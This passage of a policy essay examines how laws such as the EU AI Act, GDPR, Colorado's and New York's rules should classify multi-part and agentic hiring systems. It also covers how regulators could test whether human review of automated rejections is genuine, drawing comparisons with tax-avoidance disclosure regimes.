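| End result | An intention from the outset to produce a ranked shortlist | Joined |
| Interdependence | Modules that would be pointless without one another | Rater and sorter joined; tagger open to argument |
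| SCHUFA judgment | Nothing is joined, but an output on which the employer draws strongly counts as a decision | The rating probably counts; the tags are uncertain |
| Commission's draft | Joint outputs that materially influence who gets an interview | One high-risk system, tagger included |

The binding commitment test fails here as it did in the McDonald's case. Three cancellable contracts are normal business practice, so the employer could escape the test without a lawyer's help.

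The end result test easily covers the employer, but on its own it would cover too much. Everything an employer does in recruitment aims at filling the job, including posting the advertisement and booking a room, so a regulator would have to group the room-booking software with the ranking. The Commission's condition that the outputs influence the decision excludes such software.

The sorter depends on the rater's ratings, and the rater depends on the tagger's tags. The tagger may not be interdependent with the other two, because an employer could plausibly want a searchable set of CVs for its own sake, much as the Trues' lease companies bought leases to resell. The best evidence of interdependence would be technical, such as a manual that requires the rater to receive tags in the tagger's exact format. The termination clause was similar evidence in the grocery merger.

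SCHUFA's chain had one agency and one lender, while this one has three vendors and an employer. The rating is the closest thing to a credit score. The employer draws strongly on the rating, and the rating draws strongly on the tags, but the judgment doesn't settle whether this makes the tags a decision too.

The rater would be high-risk on its own, since rating people against a job evaluates them. A careful designer would avoid that too. Suppose the tagger lists skills, a second AI program turns the recruiter's notes into a job description with five required skills, and a spreadsheet counts how many of the five each applicant has. Each AI program on its own matches an example the Commission would exempt, and the spreadsheet isn't AI. But together they rank 10,000 people, and only the rule on joint outputs can cover the combination.

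Somebody must still apply that rule. Each vendor classifies its own module before selling it, according to the use it intends. The tagger's vendor may also sell to libraries and not know what a customer will connect to its product. The employer knows because it made the connections. Under the AI Act, an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so the employer is the likeliest provider of the combined system. An employer that split the scorer to escape a deployer's duties could therefore take on the heavier duties of a provider.

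### Agents that never reject anybody

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by choosing and taking many actions itself, such as opening files, searching the web and sending emails, so it can split a decision into a continuous series of steps. Suppose the employer tells one, "Fill the 50 interview slots from the applications inbox." The agent reads the applications, takes notes, compares them, writes to 50 people and books the rooms. It sends no rejections, and the other 9,950 applicants hear nothing.

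Say the agent goes through the pile sixty times, and each time sets aside the 5 percent of remaining applications that look least worth reading further. No single pass does much. After sixty passes, though, only about 460 applications are left, because

10,000 × 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 460.

Colorado's 2026 Act counts only factors that are more than trivial. An employer that examined the agent one pass at a time might call each pass trivial, even though the passes together removed 95 percent of the applicants.

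The outcome of any legal test therefore depends on the unit it applies to. One candidate is the call, a single request to a model or another program. Calls are easy to observe because software companies commonly log and charge for them, but the engineer decides how many there are. With 120 passes, the agent would reach the same 460 people by setting aside only about 2.5 percent of those remaining each time. A legal threshold for each call would be as easy to evade as New York's rule about weights.

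Another candidate is the task the deployer gave the agent. The Commission's draft comes close to this, since its rule on joint systems covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls this a "particularly helpful signal" as agents spread. The task also fits the end result test. In the oil lease case, it helped the Trues that they didn't know where a lease would end up, but an employer that asks an agent for 50 interviews knows the end result even if it can't predict any of the steps.

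The weakness is that the deployer words the task. An employer could tell a general-purpose assistant to "keep the inbox under control", and the assistant might leave most job applications unanswered. The AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose, and the provider never intended the assistant for hiring. The draft also expects the provider to classify the system before sale, but an agent may choose its tools only when it runs, so there would be no combined configuration to classify at the time of sale.

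The remaining candidate is the effect on a person. A regulator would start from one applicant who did or didn't get an interview and gather every output that contributed. The applicant would remain the starting point however many calls an engineer split the task into. The SCHUFA judges did something similar when they read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation that significantly affects somebody.

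This unit also has drawbacks. The effect is known only afterwards, but providers and employers need to know their duties in advance. If the agent stops reading an applicant's file after the third pass, nothing happens to her on a particular date, so the law would have to count the failure to consider her as an effect. And if the agent searches online profiles instead of an inbox, nobody has a list of the people it passed over.

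The task works best as a trigger before anyone uses the agent, because it is the only thing the provider and the employer can examine at that point. The effect works better afterwards, because it shows whether the stated task was the real one. If an assistant that only "manages the inbox" turns out to have decided who got interviews, the employer was using it to hire. The call is useful as evidence of both the task and the effect, but it makes a poor trigger.

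### Who can see the whole chain

In OQ's case, two firms each held part of the explanation. An agent can involve four or more firms, and each can truthfully say that it doesn't know why a particular applicant heard nothing. The company that supplies the language model sees the text of each call but may not see what the agent did next. The vendor of the agent software may see the sequence of actions, depending on where the software runs. The owner of a CV database sees the agent's searches. The employer has its own instruction and the list of 50 interviews, but may not have looked at any of the steps in between.

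To reconstruct that, somebody would need records that connect across the firms:

- an identifier for each applicant that every system carries along;
- what each system produced about her, and which version produced it;
- what the agent did next, including when it set her application aside;
- whether she got the interview.

The amount of data is manageable. In the sixty-pass example, the agent makes about 191,000 application assessments. At one kilobyte per assessment, the record takes up roughly 190 megabytes, which would fit on a phone.

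Connecting records across separate firms is difficult because they use different identifiers and some will refuse to share details, as SCHUFA refused to reveal its weights. A complete log also contains 191,000 judgments about 10,000 people, most of whom never got the job. The GDPR allows organisations to keep only the personal data they need, so a chain of this kind needs coded identifiers and a deletion date.

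The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, so an employer that has classed its agent as an office assistant needn't have any. The employer is still well placed to get them, because it chose the agent, connected it to the inbox, and can require records in its contracts. But it can just as easily choose vendors that keep none, and then an applicant who asks why she never heard back will be told only that no record exists.

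## When does human review make a decision human?

Even a complete record may show only that somebody pressed a button. In arrangement (b), an assistant approves the software's 9,500 rejections at five seconds each, and the log has her name beside every one. Several laws stop treating a decision as automated once a person has really reviewed it. Whether her 13 hours of approvals count as real review depends on what those laws require of the reviewer.

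### The standards side by side

The EU's data protection authorities set the oldest of these standards in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018), which called for human review to be more than "a token gesture". According to Hunton's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

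*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, repeats the authorities' warning that a company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". To show what a reviewer can add, it gives the example of an algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. The reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers have no room to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

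The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted a more detailed list of requirements for human review in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the data behind it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs training in the system's logic, limitations and risks. Helping to design the software doesn't make someone a reviewer, because that work happens long before anyone applies.

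The employer has to meet these criteria for every decision. If the recruiter read a random 400 of the 9,500 rejected applications, the other 9,100 rejections would still be automated. The draft isn't final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

California's three conditions are similar to the British ones. Colorado also requires that the reviewer consider the available primary evidence, which in hiring would include the application itself, and that she not "default to the system output". It is the only one of these standards that expressly forbids this habit, which is what makes arrangement (b) a sham.

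| Standard | What the reviewer needs | What she has to do | What real review achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authorities | Authority and competence to change the decision | Assess all the relevant data | Article 22 doesn't apply |
| ICO draft | Authority, discretion and training | Consider the relevant data in every case, before the decision takes effect | The UK rules on automated decisions don't apply |
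| California | Authority, and knowledge of how to interpret the output | Review the output together with other relevant information | The regulations don't apply |
| Colorado | Authority, training, and information about the output's purpose, limits and main factors | Consider the primary evidence and not default to the output | The employer satisfies a right that applicants have after a rejection |
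| Draft EU guidelines on the AI Act | Not relevant to classification | Not relevant to classification | The system stays high-risk, and oversight is one of the resulting duties |

None of these texts sets a minimum time per case, although time is what the assistant in arrangement (b) most obviously lacks.

In the first three rows, real review removes duties, so employers have a reason to claim they do it. Colorado requires review only after a rejection, but it might also matter earlier. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a company might argue that software doesn't "materially influence" a decision if a person checks every output against the inputs and judges independently. Colorado's repealed 2024 Act required review wherever it was technically feasible, but the new one requires it only where it is commercially reasonable, so an employer with 9,500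 rejections can refuse more easily.

Adding a reviewer doesn't take a ranking tool out of the AI Act's high-risk class either. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that applies to high-risk systems.

The British regulator, the ICO, gives the two uses of review different names in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). "Human involvement" happens while somebody is making the decision and determines whether the rules apply. "Human intervention" is the review that a person can request after an automated decision, and however good an employer's review is, the decision still counts as automated.

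### Uber, Ola and the red candidates

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the employees' part was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. Uber therefore had to explain the logic behind the decisions to the drivers.

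In a parallel case the same day, the judges ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used its automatically generated fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which affected drivers' work.

The case against Uber depended on evidence the company held. If the hiring employer had to defend arrangement (b) in the same way, it would need to show what the assistant knew about the jobs and what she did with each application, and a log with her name in it 9,500 times would be poor evidence of either.

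In a later Uber case concerning the same article, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022, after a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover. The authority found that software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low.

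The Dutch finding against Uber rests on the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint. So the decision doesn't help much with employers that have a reviewer. Uber disputes the facts. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that Uber has appealed. If the judges accept that people took part, they will have to decide whether those people did enough.

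For *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's ICO questioned employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that the tools did more than that, since managers often had too many applications to review and were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring ones.

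One case study in that report is close to arrangement (b). A recruitment tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everybody's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated. It also points out that one recruitment round can contain both kinds of decision, since only the successful candidates get a human judgment.

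The same pattern appears in the plain hiring system, where the recruiter reads 500 applications and ignores the rest. Having the assistant click on the other 9,500 doesn't put them in the same category as the 500 the recruiter read. The regulator lets employers choose between reviewing every candidate properly and admitting that the decisions are automated, which means giving candidates the safeguards.

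### What reviewers do with advice

Those employers generally told the regulator that they required hiring managers to review the scores. Governments also ask people to check software. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. He argued that these policies can do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results. He would require the agency to produce evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that its reviewers can oversee it.

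In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that the phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to mean anything in practice. They point out that a legal exemption for systems with a human role gives companies a reason to claim such a role without describing it.

Experiments support some of Green's pessimism. In one at the University of Washington, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI tool. The candidates being compared were equally qualified but differed in race. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the tool favoured one group, people tended to favour the same group, and when the tool was severely biased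 they followed its recommendations in up to 90 percent of cases.

These participants weren't professional recruiters, and nobody's career depended on their choices. They also had little reason to resist the software's recommendation, since following it is a sensible way to break a tie between equally good candidates. No single choice looks like a mistake, and the harm shows up only when somebody adds up the choices by race. A conscientious reviewer who checks each application for errors could therefore still pass on the software's bias.

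For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, because they made less effort and relied on the AI more. A vendor that improves its scoring tool may therefore weaken the human review, even if the employer's procedure stays the same.

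The design of the reviewer's screen also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 2,800 people AI suggestions to check. People who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. In arrangement (b), the employer could get the same result without improper instructions by making approval one click and reversal a form with three mandatory fields.

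The broadest evidence is less discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions rather than creating something. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. People with AI also usually did better than people without it, so these results are no reason to keep software away from recruiters, but they do suggest that an employer can't assume a reviewer improves on a good tool.

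### What an agreement rate shows

An employer defending its reviewer will probably start with numbers from its own system, and the easiest to produce is how often she agrees with the software. The assistant in arrangement (b) might confirm 98 percent of the rejections because she approves whatever the software decides, or because she reviews carefully and the software is accurate.

Suppose software rejects 9,500 people and is wrong about 190 of them, or 2 percent. A careful reviewer reverses 171 of the wrong rejections and 19 correct ones, so she agrees with the software 98 percent of the time. An assistant who reads nothing and reverses 190 rejections at random, because her manager told her that a few reversals look good, has the same agreement rate. On average, the assistant corrects about four of the software's mistakes.

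High agreement is almost unavoidable when nearly everybody loses. If two people each reject 95 percent of the applicants by drawing lots, they agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905,

or about 90 percent of them, without either knowing anything about the applicants.

The ICO recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions after complaints, since frequent changes may mean that the software has a problem. The rate is useful for spotting such problems, but an employer or inspector can't use it to determine whether the reviewer was paying attention.

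### Fifty planted errors

A better test uses cases whose right answers are already known. A tester takes 50 applications that an experienced panel has judged strong, gives them low scores, and mixes them in with the ordinary rejections. If the careful reviewer catches 90 percent of errors, she will find about 45 of the 50. The assistant who reverses 2 percent at random will find about one. The assistant's chance of finding five or more is roughly one in 300, so the two are very hard to confuse.

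Airports already use this method to test their security staff, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. It also adds little work, since a careful reviewer can get through 50 extra applications in two and a half hours, and the assistant in arrangement (b) would finish them in about four minutes.

Most real reviewers will fall somewhere in between, and then a law needs a pass mark. Suppose it is 40 out of 50:

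| Share of errors the reviewer normally catches | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 2% | practically none |

Fifty errors are enough to expose sham review but too few to grade decent reviewers precisely. A regulator could set the pass mark much lower, say at 15, and use the test only to identify people who aren't reading. Honest employers would then be unlikely to fail through bad luck.

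Employers could also game the pass mark. An employer that plants its own errors can choose ones too obvious to miss, or mark them in a way that staff learn to recognise. It can run the test in a quiet week with its best recruiter, then go back to spending five seconds on each case. To prevent this, someone outside the employer would have to choose the errors and put them into the live queue without warning.

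The share of errors in the queue matters too. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. With 50 planted errors and 190 real ones among 9,550 rejections, about one in 40 is wrong. An employer that tests its staff on a special batch in which half the rejections are wrong will overestimate how many errors they catch in the real queue.

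Even a well-run test measures only whether a reviewer notices strong applicants whom the software rejected. It doesn't measure whether she follows the software when two applicants are equally good, and participants in the Washington experiment reproduced the software's bias in that situation. An audit of selection rates by race or sex would still be necessary.

### Seconds per case

Review time is simpler to measure, because most software already records it. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 20 words in five seconds. Reading a 500-word CV takes two minutes, not including the time needed to assess it.

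In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of accepted tests and procedures, and passed mismatches to a doctor to sign off. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 at a time took ten seconds.

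Cigna called the report misleading. It said the process was a simple way of matching codes that used no artificial intelligence and helped pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody was refused care, because the review took place after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay the bill if the claim is denied.

Patients sued in a California federal court in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let others go ahead. The ruling concerned whether the allegations could support a case, so it didn't establish how long the doctors had spent on review or whether that was enough.

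A doctor may need only a few seconds to review a claim with a code that the plan plainly excludes, and a recruiter can quickly see that an applicant for a nursing post has no nursing licence. A legal minimum of, for example, one minute per case would waste time on such cases. Short review times are suspicious when the decision requires judgment, as it does when software has scored someone 48 out of 100.

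Review times are also easy to fake. The assistant can leave each application open while she does something else, or open 30 at once. Averages can mislead even if nobody is cheating. In arrangement (b), the recruiter spends three minutes on each of the top 500 applications, and the assistant spends five seconds on each of the others. The average is about 14 seconds, which describes neither person's reviews. An inspector would do better to look at the times for rejected applicants alone, and at whether anybody opened their CVs.

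### Judging before seeing the score

Another way to find out whether a reviewer thinks for herself is to have her decide before she sees the software's answer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a delivery company where an algorithm uses the customer's rating to assess whether a complaint deserves investigation, and an employee separately judges whether the complaint is specific and serious enough. The company decides only after both have finished.

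The same paper shows why it matters whether reviewers record their own view before seeing an algorithm's rating. A recruiter interviews an applicant and thinks she lacks leadership qualities, then sees that an algorithm has rated the applicant's leadership 9, based on her cover letter. The recruiter can't support her impression with anything as definite as a score, and may begin to doubt herself. If she had to record her view first, the employer would at least know if she changed her mind.

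Doing this for all 9,500 rejected applicants would take the full 475 hours, so an employer would normally do it for a sample. The sample has to include both shortlisted and rejected applicants. If it contained only people the software had rejected, an assistant who wrote "reject" every time would always agree with the software and appear to have excellent judgment. With 100 shortlisted and 100 rejected applicants in random order, she would agree with it on exactly half. Reading these 200 applications properly would take ten hours.

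An employer could cheat by leaking the score, for example by sorting the supposedly blind list from best to worst. It could also let reviewers edit their first answer. Software can easily prevent both by randomising the order and locking the first answer, provided that someone other than the employer checks that it does.

All these measures become less reliable once the employer knows which one the inspector will use. The employer can easily produce a few reversals or a long average reading time. Without reading the applications, it is much harder to catch errors that somebody else has hidden, and getting the employer to read them is what the law was meant to achieve.

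### Should real review still earn an exemption?

Because human review is easy to fake, a legislator might prefer to ignore it, as the AI Act does when it classifies systems. The objection is that a firm that pays for real review then gets no legal benefit from it.

The employer in the discussion of purpose tests would spend $19,000 to have recruiters read the 9,500 applications, or $4,000 after subtracting the value of the better hires. Complying with the law would cost it $40,000. It will pay for the recruiters only if doing so exempts it from the law. The exemption may therefore benefit the 9,500 applicants more than an audit would.

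But at the same hourly wage, arrangement (b) costs about $530. If nobody checks, the exemption rewards clicking more than reading, and an honest employer pays $3,470 more than a dishonest one. Suppose an inspector uses planted errors, which a clicking assistant almost never survives, and an employer that fails has to pay the $40,000 it tried to avoid. Clicking is then cheaper only as long as

530 + p × 40,000 < 4,000,

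where p is the chance of an inspection. That holds when p is below about 8.7 percent, so testing one employer in eleven would be enough to make real review the better choice.

The result depends on what the employer gains from good reviewers. If the employer gained nothing from better hires, the inspector would have to test nearly half of all employers. A penalty on top of the $40,000 would reduce that share. The inspector also needs to know which employers claim the exemption. New York's department, for example, does not know this.

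Employers have less reason to seek an exemption when complying with the rule takes little work. In London, an employer that admits to automated decisions has to inform the applicants, hear their objections and offer human intervention. If 5 percent of the 9,500 applicants asked for a review, the employer would spend about 24 hours on 475 reviews, while reading every application would take 475 hours. Few employers will choose real review just to avoid those duties. Arrangement (b) would save about ten hours, so its main attraction to a London employer is that applicants never learn they could have objected.

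The case for an exemption also assumes that a careful person serves applicants better than software does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that this isn't always true, because people have biases that an algorithm may not have. Suppose an employer in New York replaces a scoring tool that passed its bias audit with a conscientious recruiter who prefers graduates of her own university. The city's law would no longer apply, and nobody would have to audit the recruiter. An exemption for real review would encourage this kind of switch.

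## Who should classify, and who should have to prove it?

An employer that claims an exemption for human review normally decides for itself that its review is genuine. The first decision stands unless someone reopens the case, so the same definition can cover very different numbers of systems depending on who applies it first.

Suppose the classification of 40 out of 100 products is in honest doubt, which is about the share that the appliedAI Initiative could not classify. If providers decide first, they may leave all 40 outside the law. If the authority then challenges five of those decisions and wins four times, the law covers four of the 40. If the law instead treats doubtful products as covered until the provider shows otherwise, and fifteen providers prepare a case and ten succeed, the law covers 30 of the 40.

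### The provider's own file

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider classifies its own system first. If it relies on the filter in Article 6(3), it must document its assessment before selling the system and must register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the file should describe the system's intended purpose, why it falls on the high-risk list, which of the filter's conditions it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must give this file to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, on request.

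The guidelines say a provider may use the filter if it "can demonstrate" that a condition is met. That puts the burden of proof on the provider, but it doesn't have to convince anyone else until an authority asks. If it concludes that the filter applies, its customers' duties as deployers fall away along with its own. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy, but an employer has little reason to look hard, since it also saves money when a vendor wrongly uses the filter.

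Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt a classification can examine the system and order the provider to comply. It can fine a provider that ignores the order, or one that misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and then complies only has to meet the obligations it already had. The Act therefore applies a purpose test when the authority decides whether to fine a provider for misclassification, and the authority has to prove the purpose.

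Registration also has a gap, because it applies only to systems that the provider admits are on the high-risk list. The vendor in arrangement (a), which calls its score an "insight" and excludes hiring in its terms, would say its product was never on the list and would not register it.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to abolish this registration. It argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that exempted systems pose no significant risk, so registering them is a "disproportionate compliance burden". Providers would still have had to write the assessment and show it to authorities on request. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, welcomed the change as a relief for a vast number of businesses.

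The Commission's own staff estimated that the saving on registration would be at most €148,500 a year, or €100 for each of 1,485 companies. That is about 0.05% of the total for the whole package, which was supposed to save at least €297 million.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, cited those figures in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They argued that without registration, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption uncritically, deployers would lose a way to check what they were buying, and authorities would lose the early notice that might lead them to ask for a file. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), which summarises a letter from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals, warned that the Act could become a form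 of self-regulation.

The Commission assumes that the provider classified its system correctly, which registration helps others check. If every exempted system were harmless, the €100 would be wasted, but others can't verify that when the provider keeps the documentation to itself.

A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in April that the Council and the Parliament had both restored the duty to register, and the duty survived the negotiations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form, deleting the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is sold. An entry will still name the provider, the product, its purpose and the condition the provider claims.

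That gives the critics less than it seems to. The EDPB and EDPS had defended registration partly because it showed the public why a provider considered its system harmless. A reader of the database will now see, for example, that a vendor claims its CV-sorting software performs a "narrow procedural task". That may be enough to raise suspicion, but the reader won't see the vendor's argument. A national authority also won't learn from the entry whether the product is on sale in its country. Since the rules on listed systems don't apply yet, there is no record of how providers use the filter.

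### What tax authorities make people disclose

Tax authorities faced the same difficulty earlier. Taxpayers also classify their own transactions, and a scheme can look like an ordinary line on a return. Several countries now require people to report schemes that have certain warning signs, whether or not the schemes work.

Britain's regime, Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), dates from 2004. A promoter, a firm that designs or sells a scheme, generally must report it to HMRC within five days of offering it to clients. HMRC issues a reference number, which clients put on their tax returns. The duty to report depends on features known as hallmarks, such as a promoter's wish to keep the scheme secret from competitors or its ability to charge a premium fee. Hallmarks are easier to recognise than abuse, and a promoter can report a scheme without conceding that it fails.

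In the United States, taxpayers must report transactions that the IRS has listed as abusive, and those with warning signs such as a confidentiality clause or a promise to refund the adviser's fee if the tax benefit fails. The adviser must also report and keep a list of clients, so the IRS can compare two accounts of the same deal. In 2018, the EU adopted a similar rule, DAC6, for cross-border arrangements. Under it, advisers usually have 30 days to report, and member states share the reports with each other.

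The duty to disclose is a trigger as well, so schemes can fall outside it, as the two British property schemes did.

### Whether disclosure reduced schemes

British promoters reported several hundred schemes a year at first and far fewer later. They may have invented fewer schemes or reported fewer of them, and the count alone can't show which. The missing audits in New York were ambiguous in the same way.

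Disclosure did help the government react. In February 2012 a bank told HMRC about two schemes, and the Treasury closed both, one of them retrospectively. The Treasury estimated that more than £500 million in tax was at stake. But in a report that November, the UK's National Audit Office found that promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year and that HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. It concluded that disclosure had changed the market but had done little to stop the most contrived schemes.

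In 2014 Parliament let HMRC demand the disputed tax from users of disclosed schemes while the case was still running, so clients no longer kept the money for years. HMRC's estimates of the tax lost to schemes marketed to individuals fell by more than half over the following years. The general anti-abuse rule and new sanctions on promoters arrived at around the same time, so nobody can credit disclosure with the whole fall. The change also gave promoters a stronger reason to argue that their schemes didn't need a scheme reference number.

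An American case separates the effects better. Investors bought shares in partnerships that owned land and gave up the right to develop it. They then used inflated valuations to deduct several times what they had paid. The IRS listed these deals at the end of 2016, which meant participants had to report them, but IRS figures showed the deductions still growing in 2018. Congress largely ended the practice in December 2022 by disallowing most deductions of more than two and a half times the investment. The IRS had learned from the reports who was involved and how much they claimed, but investors stopped only when they lost the tax benefit.

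A register of exempted AI systems can show an authority where to look and which exemption condition vendors stretch most often, but it probably won't discourage many vendors unless the authority follows up.

### Penalties without fault

American tax law penalises transactions that lack economic substance, whatever the taxpayer intended. The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts and 40 percent if it did not. A favourable legal opinion is no defence. The American tax authority therefore avoids the argument about motive that a European authority would face under Article 80.

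The discount for disclosure is a weak incentive for taxpayers with bad schemes. Suppose the IRS would find an undisclosed scheme 30 percent of the time and always win. With a 40 percent penalty, the taxpayer expects to pay 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 times the tax at stake. Disclosure cuts the penalty to 20 percent, so it is cheaper only if the chance of losing stays below 0.42 / 1.2 = 35 percent. Disclosure is meant to make examination more likely, so for a bad scheme it will usually raise the chance of losing above 35 percent. The discount mainly benefits taxpayers who expect to win, or who expect the IRS to find out anyway.

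No-fault penalties also punish people who made reasonable mistakes. Tax advisers have decades of decisions to consult, while providers of AI systems have a draft guideline and no judgments. If every misclassification led to a large fine, many providers whose systems are properly exempt would comply anyway to be safe. A legislator may not mind this unnecessary compliance for CV-ranking software, but it would be wasteful for software that detects duplicate files.

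### Outside opinions before the dispute

Uncertainty of this kind is easier to accept if someone independent can resolve it. HMRC can't normally apply the UK's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) to an arrangement until it has referred the arrangement to the GAAR Advisory Panel. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account. HMRC can also use an opinion on one scheme against other people who bought the same scheme.

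Nearly all the opinions that the panel has published since 2017 have gone against the taxpayer. But HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has little reason to refer weak ones, so we can't infer from these opinions how the panel would treat a borderline case. The threat of referral may have had more effect than the opinions, because a taxpayer who gives up the tax advantage early enough can avoid the 60 percent penalty.

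A similar panel could suit AI classification. Most judges will never have considered whether three modules form one system, or whether a recruiter's ratings have any effect. The panel publishes its opinions without the taxpayers' names, so other advisers can also learn from them where the limits are. But the process is slow. The gold bullion scheme took six years to get from the panel to a tribunal, and a vendor may replace its software several times in that time.

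A taxpayer can also ask for a ruling before acting. The Australian Taxation Office gives private rulings free, including on its general anti-avoidance rule. A ruling binds the office only for the facts the taxpayer described, and the office publishes an edited version without identifying details. Britain offers no formal clearance under its anti-abuse rule, and the IRS ordinarily refuses to rule on whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant. One reason is that an adviser who can ask without limit will keep varying the scheme slightly and asking again until it knows which versions the rule allows.

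Rulings on software are difficult because the facts keep changing. An employer might get a ruling that its hiring tool is exempt because a recruiter's rating outweighs the tool's score. If six months later the recruiter has less time and gives most candidates similar ratings, the score will largely determine how they rank, and the reason for the exemption will no longer hold.

### Starting from the other side

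Under a rebuttable presumption, the law assumes that a case is covered once some easily proved facts are present, and the company has to show that it isn't. The EU's Digital Markets Act takes this approach to gatekeepers. A company that meets the Act's thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and can avoid designation only with substantiated arguments that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

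Some companies have rebutted the presumption. In September 2023 the Commission designated six gatekeepers, but it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not gateways, although they met the thresholds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms and made most of its money in China. The Commission rejected this, and in July 2024 the EU's General Court upheld the decision. In each case the company, which held the evidence, had to produce it.

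The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) uses the technique in an area closer to hiring. Companies that run delivery and ride-hailing apps often treat their workers as self-employed, and so avoid minimum wages and sick pay. The Commission estimated in 2021 that up to 5.5 million people might be wrongly classified. It proposed a presumption of employment whenever a platform met two of five criteria, such as setting pay or supervising performance electronically. A platform could have escaped the presumption by redesigning its app to meet only one, much as American lawyers removed corporate features one at a time. The final text has no count and presumes employment where facts indicate direction and control under national law, and the platform must prove the opposite. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so evidence of its effects will take years.

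Spanish law has presumed since August 2021 that delivery riders are employees. Glovo, one of the largest delivery companies there, changed its app and kept using self-employed riders for more than three years, while labour inspectors imposed hundreds of millions of euros in fines and back payments. In December 2024, when its founder was about to appear before a judge in a criminal investigation, the company announced that it would employ its riders. The presumption made the cases easier to win, but Glovo agreed to employ its riders only after the cost of losing had grown very large.

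### What would change a vendor's mind

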